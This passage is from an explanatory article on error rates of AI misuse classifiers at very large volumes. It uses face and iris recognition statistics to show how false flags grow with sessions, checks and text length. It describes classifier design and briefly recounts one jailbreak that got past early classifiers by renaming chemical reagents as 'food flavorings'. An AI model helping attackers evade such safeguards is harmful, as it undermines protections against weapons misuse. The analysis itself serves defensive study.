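# Error rates of AI misuse classifiers at very large query volumes

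## What is a misuse classifier, and what counts as an error?

A misuse classifier is an automated system that scores traffic to an AI model for prohibited or dangerous use, such as help with building a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. AI companies run these classifiers alongside their chatbots and coding agents because training a model to refuse such requests is not enough. Users keep finding jailbreaks, ways of phrasing a request that get around the model's safeguards. Misuse classifiers make two kinds of error: they miss some misuse, and they flag some harmless requests. A very low rate of mistaken flags would hardly matter on a small service, but it produces a great many mistakes on the largest services, which handle billions of requests a day. Some users encounter these mistakes far more often than others.

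Researchers in biometrics, the automated recognition of people from their faces, fingerprints or irises, faced this problem decades earlier. They have worked out exact ways to count rare errors in very large searches, and much of their mathematics also applies to misuse classifiers.

### How the screening works

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its classifiers in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) as "smaller, automated AI systems" that detect when the main model receives a request for a restricted task or produces a harmful output.

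Building a misuse classifier starts with a written policy. In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), staff write a "constitution", a list of rules about which content to allow. For example, the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A language model then generates many examples of allowed and disallowed requests and responses. The developers vary these examples by translating them into other languages and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, then train the classifier to distinguish allowed from disallowed content. They also train it on harmless queries from a contractor to limit mistaken refusals.

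The finished classifier gives each piece of traffic a score that rises with the estimated chance of misuse. The provider picks a threshold, and the classifier flags anything that scores at or above it. Lowering the threshold catches more misuse but also flags more harmless requests.

Anthropic's first classifier system scored requests and responses separately. Attackers got past it by having the model write "food flavorings" in place of the names of chemical reagents, so that the response looked innocent on its own. Anthropic then replaced it with a single classifier, described in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, that scores the whole exchange, meaning one user request together with the model's response. In tests with human attackers, this cut successful jailbreaks by more than half but used 50% more compute.

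To reduce the extra computation, Anthropic added a linear probe. As a language model produces text, it computes intermediate numbers called internal activations. The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results to get a score, which takes almost no extra computation. It screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate stage, an arrangement called a cascade. The full system adds roughly 1% to the computation required, compared with 23.7% for the first generation. Since a wrong flag from the probe only triggers a second check, the mistakes users notice come from the final stage.

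A flag can lead to different outcomes. The simplest is a block, where the user gets no answer or only part of one. According to an Anthropic help page, a block can come before the response starts or partway through it, and the user can then edit the message and retry. This helps honest users who worded a question badly, but it also helps adaptive attackers, who change their requests in response to blocks.

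A gentler outcome is a fallback, in which the system sends the flagged request to a less capable model. Claude Fable 5 has worked this way since Anthropic released it in June 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and that the user got a notice.

Flags can also lead to human review or to action on the account. Review requires stored traffic, so Anthropic keeps everything sent to its most capable class of models for 30 days and logs all human access to it. In a 2025 safeguards plan, Anthropic also listed exemptions for some users and more powerful classifiers that run offline to look for jailbreak attempts. In its 2025 account of the first classifiers, Anthropic said it could monitor for users who repeatedly set them off and investigate those users more carefully.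 The effects of a mistaken flag can therefore range from a slightly worse answer to an investigation.

### Four measures from one table

Suppose a classifier screens 10,000 exchanges, and suppose someone who knows the truth has sorted them all. The numbers here are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Benign | 32 | 9,958 | 9,990 |
| Total | 40 | 9,960 | 10,000 |

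Four measures come out of this table:

- Prevalence is the share of all traffic that is true misuse: 10 of 10,000, or 0.1%.
- Recall is the share of true misuse that the classifier flags: 8 of 10, or 80%. The two misses are false negatives.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign items that the classifier flags: 32 of 9,990, or about 0.32%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are true misuse: 8 of 40, or 20%.

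The same 32 mistakes look negligible in the third line and alarming in the fourth, where they make up four out of every five flags. Both figures are valid. The FPR measures the risk that a harmless request will be flagged, and precision measures the share of a reviewer's flags that are real misuse. But overall accuracy is close to useless when misuse is this rare. The classifier in the table gets 9,966 exchanges right, while a system that never flagged anything would get 9,990 right.

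Real false positive rates can be much lower than 0.32%. Anthropic reported that its newer system refused 0.05% of harmless queries, or one in 2,000, during a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The number of mistakes depends on volume. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives the newest figure for a very large service, 1.2 billion weekly users. Rocha (2026), in *1,2 mil milhões de pessoas usam o ChatGPT todas as semanas*, attributes the same number for ChatGPT to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

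The available message counts are older than the user count. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the figure in BGR's *ChatGPT Gets Over 2.5 Billion Prompts Every Day*, and Newsio's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to hit 700 million weekly users* (2025) puts the daily total above 3 billion by August 2025. If each user still sends as many messages as in August 2025, 1.2 billion weekly users would send about 5 billion a day.

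One billion exchanges is therefore a modest round number for a day's traffic, and 0.05% of one billion is 500,000. This figure combines one company's error rate with another's volume, so it gives a rough order of magnitude but is not an estimate for either company.

### Exchanges, sessions and accounts

Published error rates for misuse classifiers use at least two different units. An exchange is one request with its response. A session is a whole conversation or agent run, which may contain one exchange or hundreds. An account may contain years of sessions.

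The 0.05% above is a share of harmless queries, so its unit is close to a single exchange. For Fable 5, Anthropic reported that the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure is up to a hundred times higher, but a session gives a classifier many chances to make a mistake. If each exchange carries a 0.05% risk of a false flag and the mistakes are independent, an agent run of 100 exchanges has a 4.9% chance of at least one. The two figures could in principle describe equally accurate classifiers, though they probably don't, since Fable 5's safeguards cover more subjects and Anthropic set them more cautiously. The session figure also includes correct triggers, so it is not a false positive rate.

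The effect is even larger for accounts. Someone who sends 20 harmless messages a day sends 7,300 in a year, and on the same assumptions, the chance that at least one is falsely flagged is about 97%. This matters when a provider considers acting against an account because of a single flag. In practice, mistakes are unlikely to be independent. They probably cluster on people whose work or hobbies are close to a forbidden subject, so many accounts get no false flags and some get dozens.

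A single comparison can mix units. Anthropic described the 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original classifiers, comparing it with that system's 0.38%. The 0.38%, however, was an increase in refusals over an unguarded model, which Anthropic measured on a sample of 5,000 conversations. The improvement may well be real, but it isn't clear that the two numbers measure the same thing.

A rate also applies only to the kind of traffic it was measured on. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on deeplearning.ai, reports that independent testers trying to evaluate Fable 5 kept getting answers from the weaker model. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%. This is compatible with a rate under 5% across all sessions, because benchmark questions are very different from typical requests.

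### How policy decides what is a false positive

The table above assumes that each exchange has been labeled as misuse or benign. The provider's policy determines where the line between them falls, and therefore how many errors are counted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". Under that definition, blocking a harmless request is not an error if the provider intended the classifier to block it.

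There are many such requests, which Anthropic calls dual-use, because the same skills serve both attackers and everyone else. Anthropic points out that scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and that the developers of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, started from toxic components of snake venom. As of August 2026, Fable 5 still deliberately passed dual-use requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to a less capable model. Anthropic does not count this as a classifier error, though it will feel like one to a vaccine researcher who has done nothing wrong and gets the weaker answer.

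If five of the eight correct flags in the table were for requests from vaccine researchers and network defenders that the policy is meant to block, the provider would still count 32 false positives and a precision of 20%. Someone who counted every blocked request from a harmless person as an error would count 37 false positives, and only three of the 40 flags would involve people with bad intentions.

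Policies also change. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Anthropic sorts cyber activity into four groups to decide whether Fable 5 should allow, monitor or block a request. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, June 2026) gave finding security vulnerabilities, which could be for defensive purposes, as an example of an ambiguous request that the classifiers block. With Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic allowed all users to look for vulnerabilities in source code. A flag on such a request could therefore have been correct in July and a false positive in September, even if the classifier had not changed.

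A harder case is the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that a provider chooses to block so as to miss less misuse. Anthropic called these blocks false positives in both June and August, even though they are deliberate. The term makes sense if one separates the policy from the threshold, because the policy allows these requests and the provider sets the threshold to block them anyway. On this reading, Anthropic's false positives include the safety margin and exclude dual-use work. But the system card's definition is loose enough to exclude both, and another provider could reasonably do so. A false positive rate is hard to interpret without a statement of what the policy is meant to block.

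Users don't see these distinctions. At launch, Fable 5 used its fallback for most requests related to biology and chemistry. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* uses the question "What is protein?" to illustrate how strict the filters were.

### Biometric search

Face recognition systems also use scores and thresholds. The software turns each photo into a numerical template and computes a similarity score for each pair of templates. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, notes that some live police systems disregard any score below 0.6. In one-to-one verification, the software compares a face with a single claimed identity, as when someone unlocks a phone. In one-to-many identification, it compares a face with everyone in a gallery of enrolled people or images, such as a police watchlist. NIST, the US standards institute,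 tested 189 algorithms on these tasks for a 2019 study of how error rates differ between groups of people. Patrick Grother, the study's lead author, stressed that the consequences of an error depend on the task. When a phone fails to recognize its owner, the owner usually only has to try again, while a false positive in a one-to-many search puts the wrong person on a list for further scrutiny.

Each task has its own error rate. The false match rate (FMR) is the chance that the software wrongly declares a match in one comparison of two different people. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the chance that a search for someone who is not in the gallery returns at least one match. Each search makes a comparison with every entry in the gallery, so the FPIR rises as the gallery grows, even if the FMR stays the same. Here too, a rate without its unit can mislead. POST reports that 10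 of the 2,077 alerts from the London Metropolitan Police's live cameras in 2024–25 were false, which is about 0.5%. It also gives a false positive rate of 0.0003%, about 1,600 times smaller, without a denominator. Dividing the same 10 false alerts by about 3.3 million scanned faces would give that second figure. If the police calculated it that way, it is close to an FPIR, because nearly all passers-by are not on a watchlist.

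## How do false matches grow with the gallery and the number of searches?

The calculation below derives the FPIR of a whole search from the FMR of one comparison in a few steps of probability. It follows NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*.

### From one comparison to a whole search

Suppose that software searches for someone who is not in a gallery of N people. Each comparison produces a false match with probability FMR, so it correctly produces no match with probability 1 − FMR. The search stays clean only if all N comparisons do. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of that is 1 − FMR multiplied by itself N times, or (1 − FMR)^N. The FPIR is the chance of the opposite, at least one false match:

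FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

This is the binomial model. When N × FMR is much smaller than 1, a search almost never produces more than one false match, so the FPIR is very close to N × FMR. The 4.9% risk of a false flag in the agent run of 100 exchanges also comes from the binomial model.

NIST tests face search on mugshot galleries of 1.6 million and 12 million people. The larger test is still in use, and IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a biometrics company, announced its latest results on it in August. For galleries of these sizes, the model gives:

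| FMR | FPIR with 1.6 million people | FPIR with 12 million people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 80% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 10 million | 15% | 70% |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.6% | 11% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.16% | 1.2% |

Even with a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million, about four out of five searches of the smaller gallery return at least one false match. The shortcut N × FMR fails in that row because it gives 1.6, which is the average number of false matches per search and can't be a probability. Some searches return several false matches, and about 20% return none.

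The shortcut also works in reverse, to find the FMR a search system needs. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), the study of 189 algorithms, notes that systems for one-to-one verification usually aim for an FMR between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. An operator who accepts one false positive per 100 searches of a million people needs an FMR of 1 in 100 million, which is a thousand times stricter than the strictest of those targets.

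Some software speeds up a search by dividing the gallery into parts and skipping most of the comparisons. This doesn't necessarily reduce false matches, since the software still looks for the most similar people in the gallery, and those are the ones likely to be falsely matched.

### More people or more searches

The expected number of false positives is the number of searches for people who are not in the gallery, multiplied by the FPIR. Running more searches and enlarging the gallery affect this number differently.

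If 10,000 people who are not in the gallery of 1.6 million pass through a checkpoint each day, an FMR of one in a billion produces about 16 false matches a day. If the number of travelers rises to a million a day, there are about 1,600 false matches, but each traveler's risk is still 0.16%. If instead the gallery grows to 12 million while the number of travelers stays at 10,000, there are about 120 false matches a day, and each traveler's risk is more than seven times higher. Both changes create more work for the staff who review matches, but a larger gallery also makes each search less reliable.

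In *Probing the Uniqueness and Randomness of IrisCodes*, John Daugman, the Cambridge computer scientist who invented the standard method of iris recognition, gives a rule for choosing a threshold. The operator multiplies the size of the gallery by the number of searches expected in a given period, then picks a threshold whose false match rate makes the risk over that many comparisons acceptable. At the borders of the United Arab Emirates, for example, about 6,000 arriving travelers a day had both eyes compared with a watchlist of 632,500 irises, which came to roughly 7 billion comparisons daily. The rule limits the total number of errors in the period. An operator who cares only about the risk to each traveler can use the gallery size alone.

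### Searching a register for duplicates

The gallery and the number of searches grow together when a government checks a national register for people who have enrolled twice. The software searches the gallery for each new applicant, then adds that applicant to it. By the end, it has compared every person with every other. N people form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the register roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Daugman calculated 1.8 × 10^15 pairs for the UK, which had about 60 million people at the time.

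Daugman, in *Understanding Biometric Entropy and Iris Capacity*, compares the growth of false matches with the birthday problem. In a group of only 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday, because 23 people form 253 pairs. Similarly, if N people enroll and every pair is compared, the chance of no false match is (1 − FMR)^(N(N − 1)/2), where FMR is the false match rate per comparison. At least one false match becomes more likely than not when N reaches about √(1.386/FMR).

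Suppose everyone in a group is compared with everyone else. With a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 1,000, which Daugman treats as a good benchmark for face recognition across varied conditions, at least one false match becomes more likely than not once the group reaches 38 people. With an FMR of one in a billion, that happens at about 37,000 people. A register of 1.2 billion people needs an FMR of about 1 in 10^18 to keep the chance of a false match near even. The population that software can handle at this level of risk grows with the square root of its accuracy, so software that is a million times more accurate can handle a population only a thousand times larger.

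This standard is stricter than most registers need, because a government can tolerate some false matches if staff check them. But applying it shows why a method that works well for a company's employees can fail for a country's population.

### Stricter thresholds for larger galleries

The Emirates' watchlist also let Daugman measure extremely rare errors. In *Results from 200 billion iris cross-comparisons* (2005), he compared each of the 632,500 irises, from people of 152 nationalities, with all the others. His software converts each iris into a 2,048-bit code and measures the Hamming distance between two codes, which is the share of bits that differ. It declares a match when the distance is at or below a threshold, so a lower threshold is stricter.

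Codes from different eyes disagree in about half of their bits. Because the bits within one code are correlated, comparing two codes is statistically like tossing a fair coin only about 245 times. Large deviations from one half are still extremely rare, and 245 tosses give fewer than 30% heads less than once in a billion tries.

These are some of the false match rates from the 200 billion comparisons:

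| Threshold (Hamming distance) | FMR | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.317 | 1 in 1 million | Measured |
| 0.287 | 1 in 96 million | Measured |
| 0.262 | 1 in 200 billion | Measured |
| 0.220 | 1 in 5 × 10^15 | Extrapolated |

Daugman recommended a threshold near 0.33 for checking a single claimed identity, and about 0.22 for finding duplicates in the whole UK population. He expected no false matches at 0.22, but by his figures the average would be 0.36 across 1.8 × 10^15 pairs, or about a 30% chance of at least one. The rate at 0.22 is also 25,000 times lower than the lowest rate that 200 billion comparisons could measure, so the recommendation depends on the coin-toss curve staying accurate far beyond the data.

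Later NIST tests mostly support the curve. In the largest, NIST compared 3.9 million iris images with 315,000 from a distant population with different occupations. This made it less likely that the same person was enrolled in both sets under different names, which would look like a false match. Daugman's paper on iris capacity reports that these 1.2 trillion comparisons came close to his predictions over a wide range. At a distance of 0.30, he had predicted one false match in 1.1 billion, and NIST measured one in 2 billion. At 0.28, the strictest threshold NIST measured, he had predicted one in 92 billion, and NIST measured one in 40 billion. These differences of about a factor of two are small for events this rare, but at 0.28 false matches were more common than predicted. The rates are much lower than those of 2005 at similar distances, so the two sets should not be combined.

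A stricter threshold also misses more true matches. Daugman estimated that a threshold of 0.22 would miss fewer than 1% of them, given good cameras and cooperative people. He thinks face recognition could not do the same job, because faces all share one basic layout and have too little random variation.

### Aadhaar

India has carried out a duplicate search on this scale for Aadhaar, its national identity number. People had a reason to enroll more than once because the number gives access to subsidies. The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) measured the system's error rates when the gallery held 84 million people. Slides by Nadhamuni, UIDAI's head of technology, give an FPIR of 0.057% and a false negative identification rate (FNIR) of 0.035%. The FNIR is the share of searches that fail to find someone who is in the gallery. UIDAI added in a January 2012 statement that staff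 manually checked the 0.14% of people whom the biometric system could not handle (UIDAI, 2012).

Deccan Herald's *Enrolment failure rate minimal* explains that with an FPIR of 0.057% and a million enrollments a day, staff would review about 570 false alarms daily. That is a manageable workload. The newspaper also took the 0.057% to mean that 99.94% of reported duplicates were real, which confuses the FPIR with precision.

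UIDAI asserted that the system would scale to the entire population. The binomial model gives a rough estimate of the errors that would result. An FPIR of 0.057% with 84 million people implies an FMR of about 7 in a trillion. At the same threshold, a gallery of 1.4 billion would have an FPIR of about 0.95%, so a million enrollments would produce about 9,500 false matches. Enrolling the first 84 million people would have produced about 24,000 false matches in total. Enrolling all 1.4 billion would produce more than 6 million, nearly 280 times as many for a population 17 times larger.

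These figures are projections, not observed counts. The authority combined several matching algorithms and could have tightened its thresholds as the register grew. But the test at 84 million supports the authority's confidence only if the authority did something like that or hired many more reviewers. The FNIR may also be too low, because the duplicates used in the test seemed to have better image quality than the population as a whole, according to Nadhamuni's slides.

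### Forecasting from small tests

Most developers can't test on tens of millions of people, so they need to forecast from smaller galleries. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) offers a method for forecasting correctness, the share of people whom a technique identifies correctly when everyone it searches for is in the gallery.

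The simplest case is matching people by exact details, such as postcode, sex and date of birth. If four people share the same details, a guess among them is right one time in four, so a group of identical records yields one correct answer on average, whatever its size. Correctness, the expected share of people identified correctly, is therefore the number of different groups in the gallery divided by the number of people. If a share p of the population has a given combination of details, the chance that a gallery of n people includes it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. This is the same binomial formula as before, used here to count correct answers instead of errors.

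Nobody knows the frequency of every combination, so Rocher and colleagues summarize the frequencies with two numbers. Entropy measures how much identifying information the details carry on average, and tail complexity measures how heavy the tail of the distribution is. Together they determine a curve that researchers can fit to results from small galleries. For example, a technique that is 99% correct among 100 people and 80% correct among 1,000 should be only about 21% correct among 10,000.

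The researchers tested the method on 476 curves. When they forecast from a sample one-tenth the size of the full gallery, the typical error was 5.1 percentage points for exact matching and 10.2 points for machine-learning techniques such as face recognition, for which the curve has no theoretical guarantee. The best rival formula was off by about 15 and 17 points respectively. With a sample one-thousandth of the full size, the typical error for machine-learning techniques rose to 23 points, not much better than the 29 points of a random guess. This casts doubt on the paper's forecast that one face recognition system could correctly identify 62% of all people on Earth from a single photo, because that forecast extrapolates more than 7,000-fold from a test on one million faces.

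The law also doesn't directly predict the FPIR, because it covers only searches for people who are in the gallery. It predicts how often similar people outrank the correct match. Most of a watchlist system's searches are for people who aren't in the gallery.

### Missed matches at a fixed FPIR

Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases missed matches, so neither error rate means much on its own. NIST therefore reports misses at a fixed FPIR. It sets the threshold so that, for example, one in 1,000 searches for people outside the gallery returns a match. It then searches for people who are in the gallery and counts the misses.

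ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that face recognition software from the Japanese company NEC had a miss rate of 0.15% at an FPIR of 0.001. Fingerprint software can have a lower miss rate. Idemia's was 0.03% at the same FPIR or lower on a set of 1.6 million images, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia PS hails progress of fingerprint biometrics at scale*. In May 2026, Biometric Update's *ROC tops NIST fingerprint identification benchmark* reported that another company, Dermalog, had no misses in one category.

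If the FPIR has to stay at 0.001 while the gallery grows, an ordinary algorithm needs a stricter threshold, so the larger gallery raises the miss rate instead of the FPIR. A buyer therefore needs to know both the gallery size and the FPIR to interpret a low miss rate.

### Algorithms whose FPIR stays flat

NIST stresses that the binomial model does not fit every algorithm. Most one-to-many algorithms compare the new photo with each gallery entry separately and sort the scores, but a significant minority work differently, and for some of these the FPIR hardly changes as the gallery grows. Grother and colleagues found this in algorithms from Idemia, NEC, Aware, Toshiba, Tevian and Real Networks.

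With an ordinary algorithm, the highest score among the wrong people tends to rise with the size of the gallery, because a larger gallery "contains more similar people" (NIST, *Candidate list score magnitudes by sex and race*, 2019). More of these high scores then pass a fixed threshold. The exceptional algorithms adjust the scores so that the highest ones for wrong people stay in about the same range whatever the size of the gallery.

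A system could adjust each similarity score based on the others from the same search. A score of 0.80 is stronger evidence of a match if the next best is 0.50 than if a thousand other people reach 0.79. The adjusted score for two photos then depends on who else is in the gallery. The comparisons are no longer independent events with a fixed false match rate (FMR), so the binomial formula does not apply.

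The effect is much like tightening the threshold as the gallery grows, which Daugman's iris software does explicitly. He explains in the University of Cambridge's *Why False Match Probability does not Accumulate in Large Database Searches* that the software calculates its threshold from the gallery size. The often-quoted false match rate of one in a million for iris recognition is therefore the rate for a whole search, and multiplying it by the gallery size counts that size twice. A small adjustment is enough for irises, because tightening the threshold by 0.01 cuts false matches nearly tenfold.

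One would expect a face recognition algorithm that keeps its FPIR flat to miss more true matches as the gallery grows, since a true match also has to stand out more in a larger gallery. The increase need not be large, though. NEC-3, one of the algorithms with a flat FPIR, was on many measures the most accurate that NIST had evaluated by 2019.

If FPIR stays flat as the gallery grows, false positives don't increase with gallery size, but they still increase with the number of searches. At an FPIR of 0.1%, a million searches for people outside the gallery produce 1,000 false positives.

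### Relatives, similar faces and poor images

The binomial formula assumes that comparisons are independent and all have the same FMR. *Searching for Doppelgangers*, a study of iris recognition, says that extrapolating from one comparison to a national database is straightforward only if everyone's non-match scores follow the same distribution.

Faces violate this assumption most clearly in families. Grother and colleagues report that identical twins cause false positives at every practical threshold, and they expect siblings to have unusually similar scores too. When they reduced one algorithm's FPIR to 0.0001, it missed half of the true matches. They pointed to twins and siblings as an explanation, and ruled out labeling mistakes as the main cause because fingerprints confirmed the identities in their mugshot data.

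A rough calculation makes this plausible. Daugman puts the share of people with an identical twin at about 1%, and Grother and colleagues estimated that their data included a few percent of US adults. If 3% of those twins are in the gallery, then 0.03% of searches will be for someone whose twin is in the gallery, which is three times the 0.01% that an FPIR of 0.0001 allows. Reaching that FPIR requires a threshold so strict that it rejects many identical twins, along with many pairs of photos that show the same person. Iris recognition doesn't have this problem, because the iris codes of identical twins differ as much as those of strangers.

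Unrelated people can also look alike. Grother and colleagues cite a US Department of Homeland Security study in which false matches were about a hundred times more common between people of the same age, sex and race than between people paired at random. An FMR measured on random pairs can therefore be far too low when young men are searched against a gallery of mostly young men.

Differences between individuals also change how errors are spread. Suppose the average FMR is one in a million and the gallery holds 1.6 million people. The formula then gives an FPIR of 80%. Now suppose all the false matches come from one-tenth of the people searched, each with an FMR of 1 in 100,000. Nearly every search for one of them returns a false match, about 16 on average, and nobody else ever gets one. The FPIR is then about 10%. The average number of false matches per search is the same in both cases, but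 in the second they always affect the same people.

Comparisons are also dependent when a gallery holds several photos of the same person. In one of NIST's tests, the gallery contained 26 million images of 12 million people. A stranger who resembles someone in one photo will probably resemble them in the others, so extra photos add less to the chance of a false match than the same number of new people would.

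Poor images raise the error rate itself. Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues (2023), in *Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification*, used about 127,000 photos of some 26,000 people. They took each person's latest photo as the search image and put the older ones in the gallery. With clear photos, the top candidate was rarely the wrong person. The researchers then blurred the search images in five steps and, in a separate test, reduced their resolution. In both tests, false identifications rose sharply once image quality fell below a certain point.

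Unlike NIST, they counted an error when a wrong person outscored the right one, with no threshold, so the results don't translate directly into an FPIR. Without a threshold, a search for someone outside the gallery always returns a wrong person, whatever the gallery's size. But the experiment matches a common police task, comparing a still from a security camera with a gallery of good identity photos. An FMR measured on identity photos is the wrong input to the formula for such a search, and the resulting error grows with each person added to the gallery.

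## What plays the part of the gallery when requests are screened?

At a given FMR, the number of mistakes a face search system makes depends on the number of searches and the size of the gallery. Running more searches multiplies the mistakes but leaves each person's risk unchanged, while a larger gallery usually raises that risk. In misuse screening, total traffic corresponds to the number of searches. Gallery size corresponds to the number of chances a classifier gets to raise a flag before the provider makes one decision, such as whether to answer a request or let an agent keep working.

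| Face search | Misuse screening |
|---|---|
| Number of searches | Number of exchanges or sessions screened |
| Gallery size | Number of checks behind one decision |
| FMR (one comparison) | FPR of one check |
| FPIR (one search) | FPR of a whole exchange or session |

An AI provider's false flags increase in proportion to its traffic. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (Dent, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of language-recognition software that wrongly assigns 0.01% of documents to a rare language, and so makes 10 million mistakes in a collection of 100 billion. More traffic doesn't make a harmless request more likely to be flagged, but additional checks do.

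### Several checks on one exchange

Providers usually screen for more than one kind of misuse. Fable 5 launched with new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, and distillation, which means copying a model by training another one on its answers. Anthropic's recent models already had classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, and Fable 5 kept these. Suppose a system has five classifiers and each wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless exchanges. If their mistakes never coincide, the system's false positive rate is 0.05%, and a sixth classifier with the same rate raises it to 0.06%. In practice the total will be smaller than the sum because some mistakes will coincide. For example, a question about a toxin could set off two classifiers at once.

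Checks also repeat while the model writes. Anthropic's exchange classifier scores the request, then scores the response repeatedly as it grows, and one flag blocks everything after it. A longer response therefore gives the classifier more chances to make a mistake. To limit this, Anthropic trained its probe on scores averaged over 16 consecutive tokens (words or word fragments), so a single odd word is unlikely to trigger a flag. The 0.05% that Anthropic reported is a share of whole queries, so it already includes all of these checks. Multiplying it by the number of checks would count them twice, the same error Daugman warned against making with the gallery in iris recognition.

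Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, measured how much the length of a text matters. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They tested them on short, harmless coding questions, then padded questions of the same kind with open-source code until they averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They also hid real attack requests in long texts. The probes differed mainly in how they turned many token scores into one:

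| Final score | FPR, short texts | FPR, long texts | Attacks missed in long texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring tokens | 1.12% | 82.14% | 0% |
| Highest point of a running average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 1.73% |
| Highest weighted average over ten tokens | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% |
| Average over the whole text | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.13% |

A probe that relies on the highest-scoring tokens is in effect running a one-to-many search, with the tokens as its gallery. The more tokens there are, the higher the top score tends to be, even if all of them are harmless. The rise from 1.12% to 82% matches the binomial model's prediction for about 150 independent chances. Averaging over the whole text removes this problem, but the probe then misses nearly all short attacks because they hardly affect the score.

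The probe in the third row largely avoids both problems, and Kramár and colleagues selected it for further experiments. Its FPR grew only as much as the binomial model predicts for about two chances, so it resembles the face recognition algorithms whose FPIR stays nearly flat as the gallery grows. The probes also differ in their internal structure, so the way they combine scores may not explain the whole gap. Still, an FPR measured on short prompts can't be assumed to hold for long ones.

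### From one exchange to a long session

The risk of interrupting a benign session grows with its length. If the FPR is 0.05% per exchange and mistakes are independent, the risk is 4.9% for a session of 100 exchanges and 39% for one of 1,000. It passes 50% at about 1,400 exchanges. To interrupt only 1% of benign sessions with 1,000 exchanges, a provider would need an FPR of about 1 in 100,000 per exchange, which is 50 times lower than 0.05%.

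Few people send 1,000 messages in one conversation, but agents can work for hours and call the model at every step. When Anthropic tested the cyber skills of the model behind Fable 5.1, one benchmark allowed 300 turns per attempt and another allowed up to six hours. If each turn counts as an exchange, a harmless 300-turn run would have a 14% chance of a false flag. Anthropic also wants its cyber classifiers to work on long agent runs more than anywhere else. It weighted their training data toward such tasks because they are what makes widespread abuse possible.

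A false flag can also do more damage in an agent run than in a chat, because a person can reword the question but an unattended agent may just send it again. In *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) warn developers that resending the request to the same model triggers the block again, since the refused content stays in the conversation history. They advise moving the conversation to the fallback model and keeping it there.

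One early mistake can therefore affect every later exchange in the session. Suppose a system with this kind of fallback had an FPR of 0.05% per exchange. The weaker model would handle, on average, about 21% of all exchanges in harmless sessions of 1,000 exchanges and about 2.5% in harmless sessions of 100.

How developers divide the work also affects how much of it the weaker model handles. According to Bricken and colleagues, when several agents work in one session, only the agent that receives the refusal moves to the weaker model. Ten agents with 100 exchanges each together have the same 39% chance of at least one false flag as a single agent with 1,000. But the weaker model would handle only about 2.5% of their exchanges, because each false flag affects only one agent's remaining work.

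A session rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how long the sessions are. At launch, Anthropic gave an upper limit of 5% for the share of Fable 5 sessions with fallbacks. A rate of 5% could mean that 0.5% of exchanges are flagged if sessions have 10 exchanges, or 0.05% if they have 100.

### Mistakes that come in clusters

The calculations so far assume that exchanges are independent. Real sessions break this assumption in at least two ways, with opposite effects on the result.

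One misunderstanding can cause several flags. If a user or agent retries a blocked request four times and the classifier flags it each time, the log contains five false positives but only one session was interrupted. If every mistake worked like this, an FPR of 0.05% per exchange would mean that only 0.01% of exchanges produced a new mistake, and about 1% of 100-exchange sessions would be interrupted, instead of the 4.9% expected if flags were independent. Something similar happens when a gallery holds several photos of one person.

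It isn't clear how clustered the flags behind Anthropic's 0.05% figure were. Anthropic measured the rate in a shadow deployment, in which the classifiers scored live traffic without blocking anything, so users had no refusals to retry. A conversation that stayed on a sensitive subject could still have produced many flags. The figure also counts every flagged query, including any real misuse, so the true FPR is slightly lower if some flags were correct.

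On the other hand, the risk may rise as a session goes on. The hundredth request in an agent run usually includes the history of the previous 99, so the classifier must score a much longer text. With a probe like the first one in the table above, late exchanges would be far riskier than early ones, and the simple calculation would underestimate the risk.

More checks don't always produce more false positives, though. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had eight language models look for errors in 237 solutions to physics problems. Each model judged solutions whole in one condition and step by step in another, where a single flagged step counted against the whole solution. Fable 5 wrongly flagged 3.3% of sound solutions when it went step by step and 3.9% when it judged them whole, although the binomial model predicts more false alarms from the step-by-step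 method. For DeepSeek's V4 Flash, a much weaker checker, the figures were 82% and 92%.

Yeadon and colleagues say that the risk of a false positive accumulates with the number of steps. But their step-by-step condition also hid the later steps and asked a different question, so it can't isolate the effect of repetition. A model may well be stricter about what counts as an error when it judges a single step. A provider can get a similar result deliberately by raising the threshold for each check as the number of checks grows, as Daugman's iris software tightens its threshold for a larger gallery.

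### Unequal users

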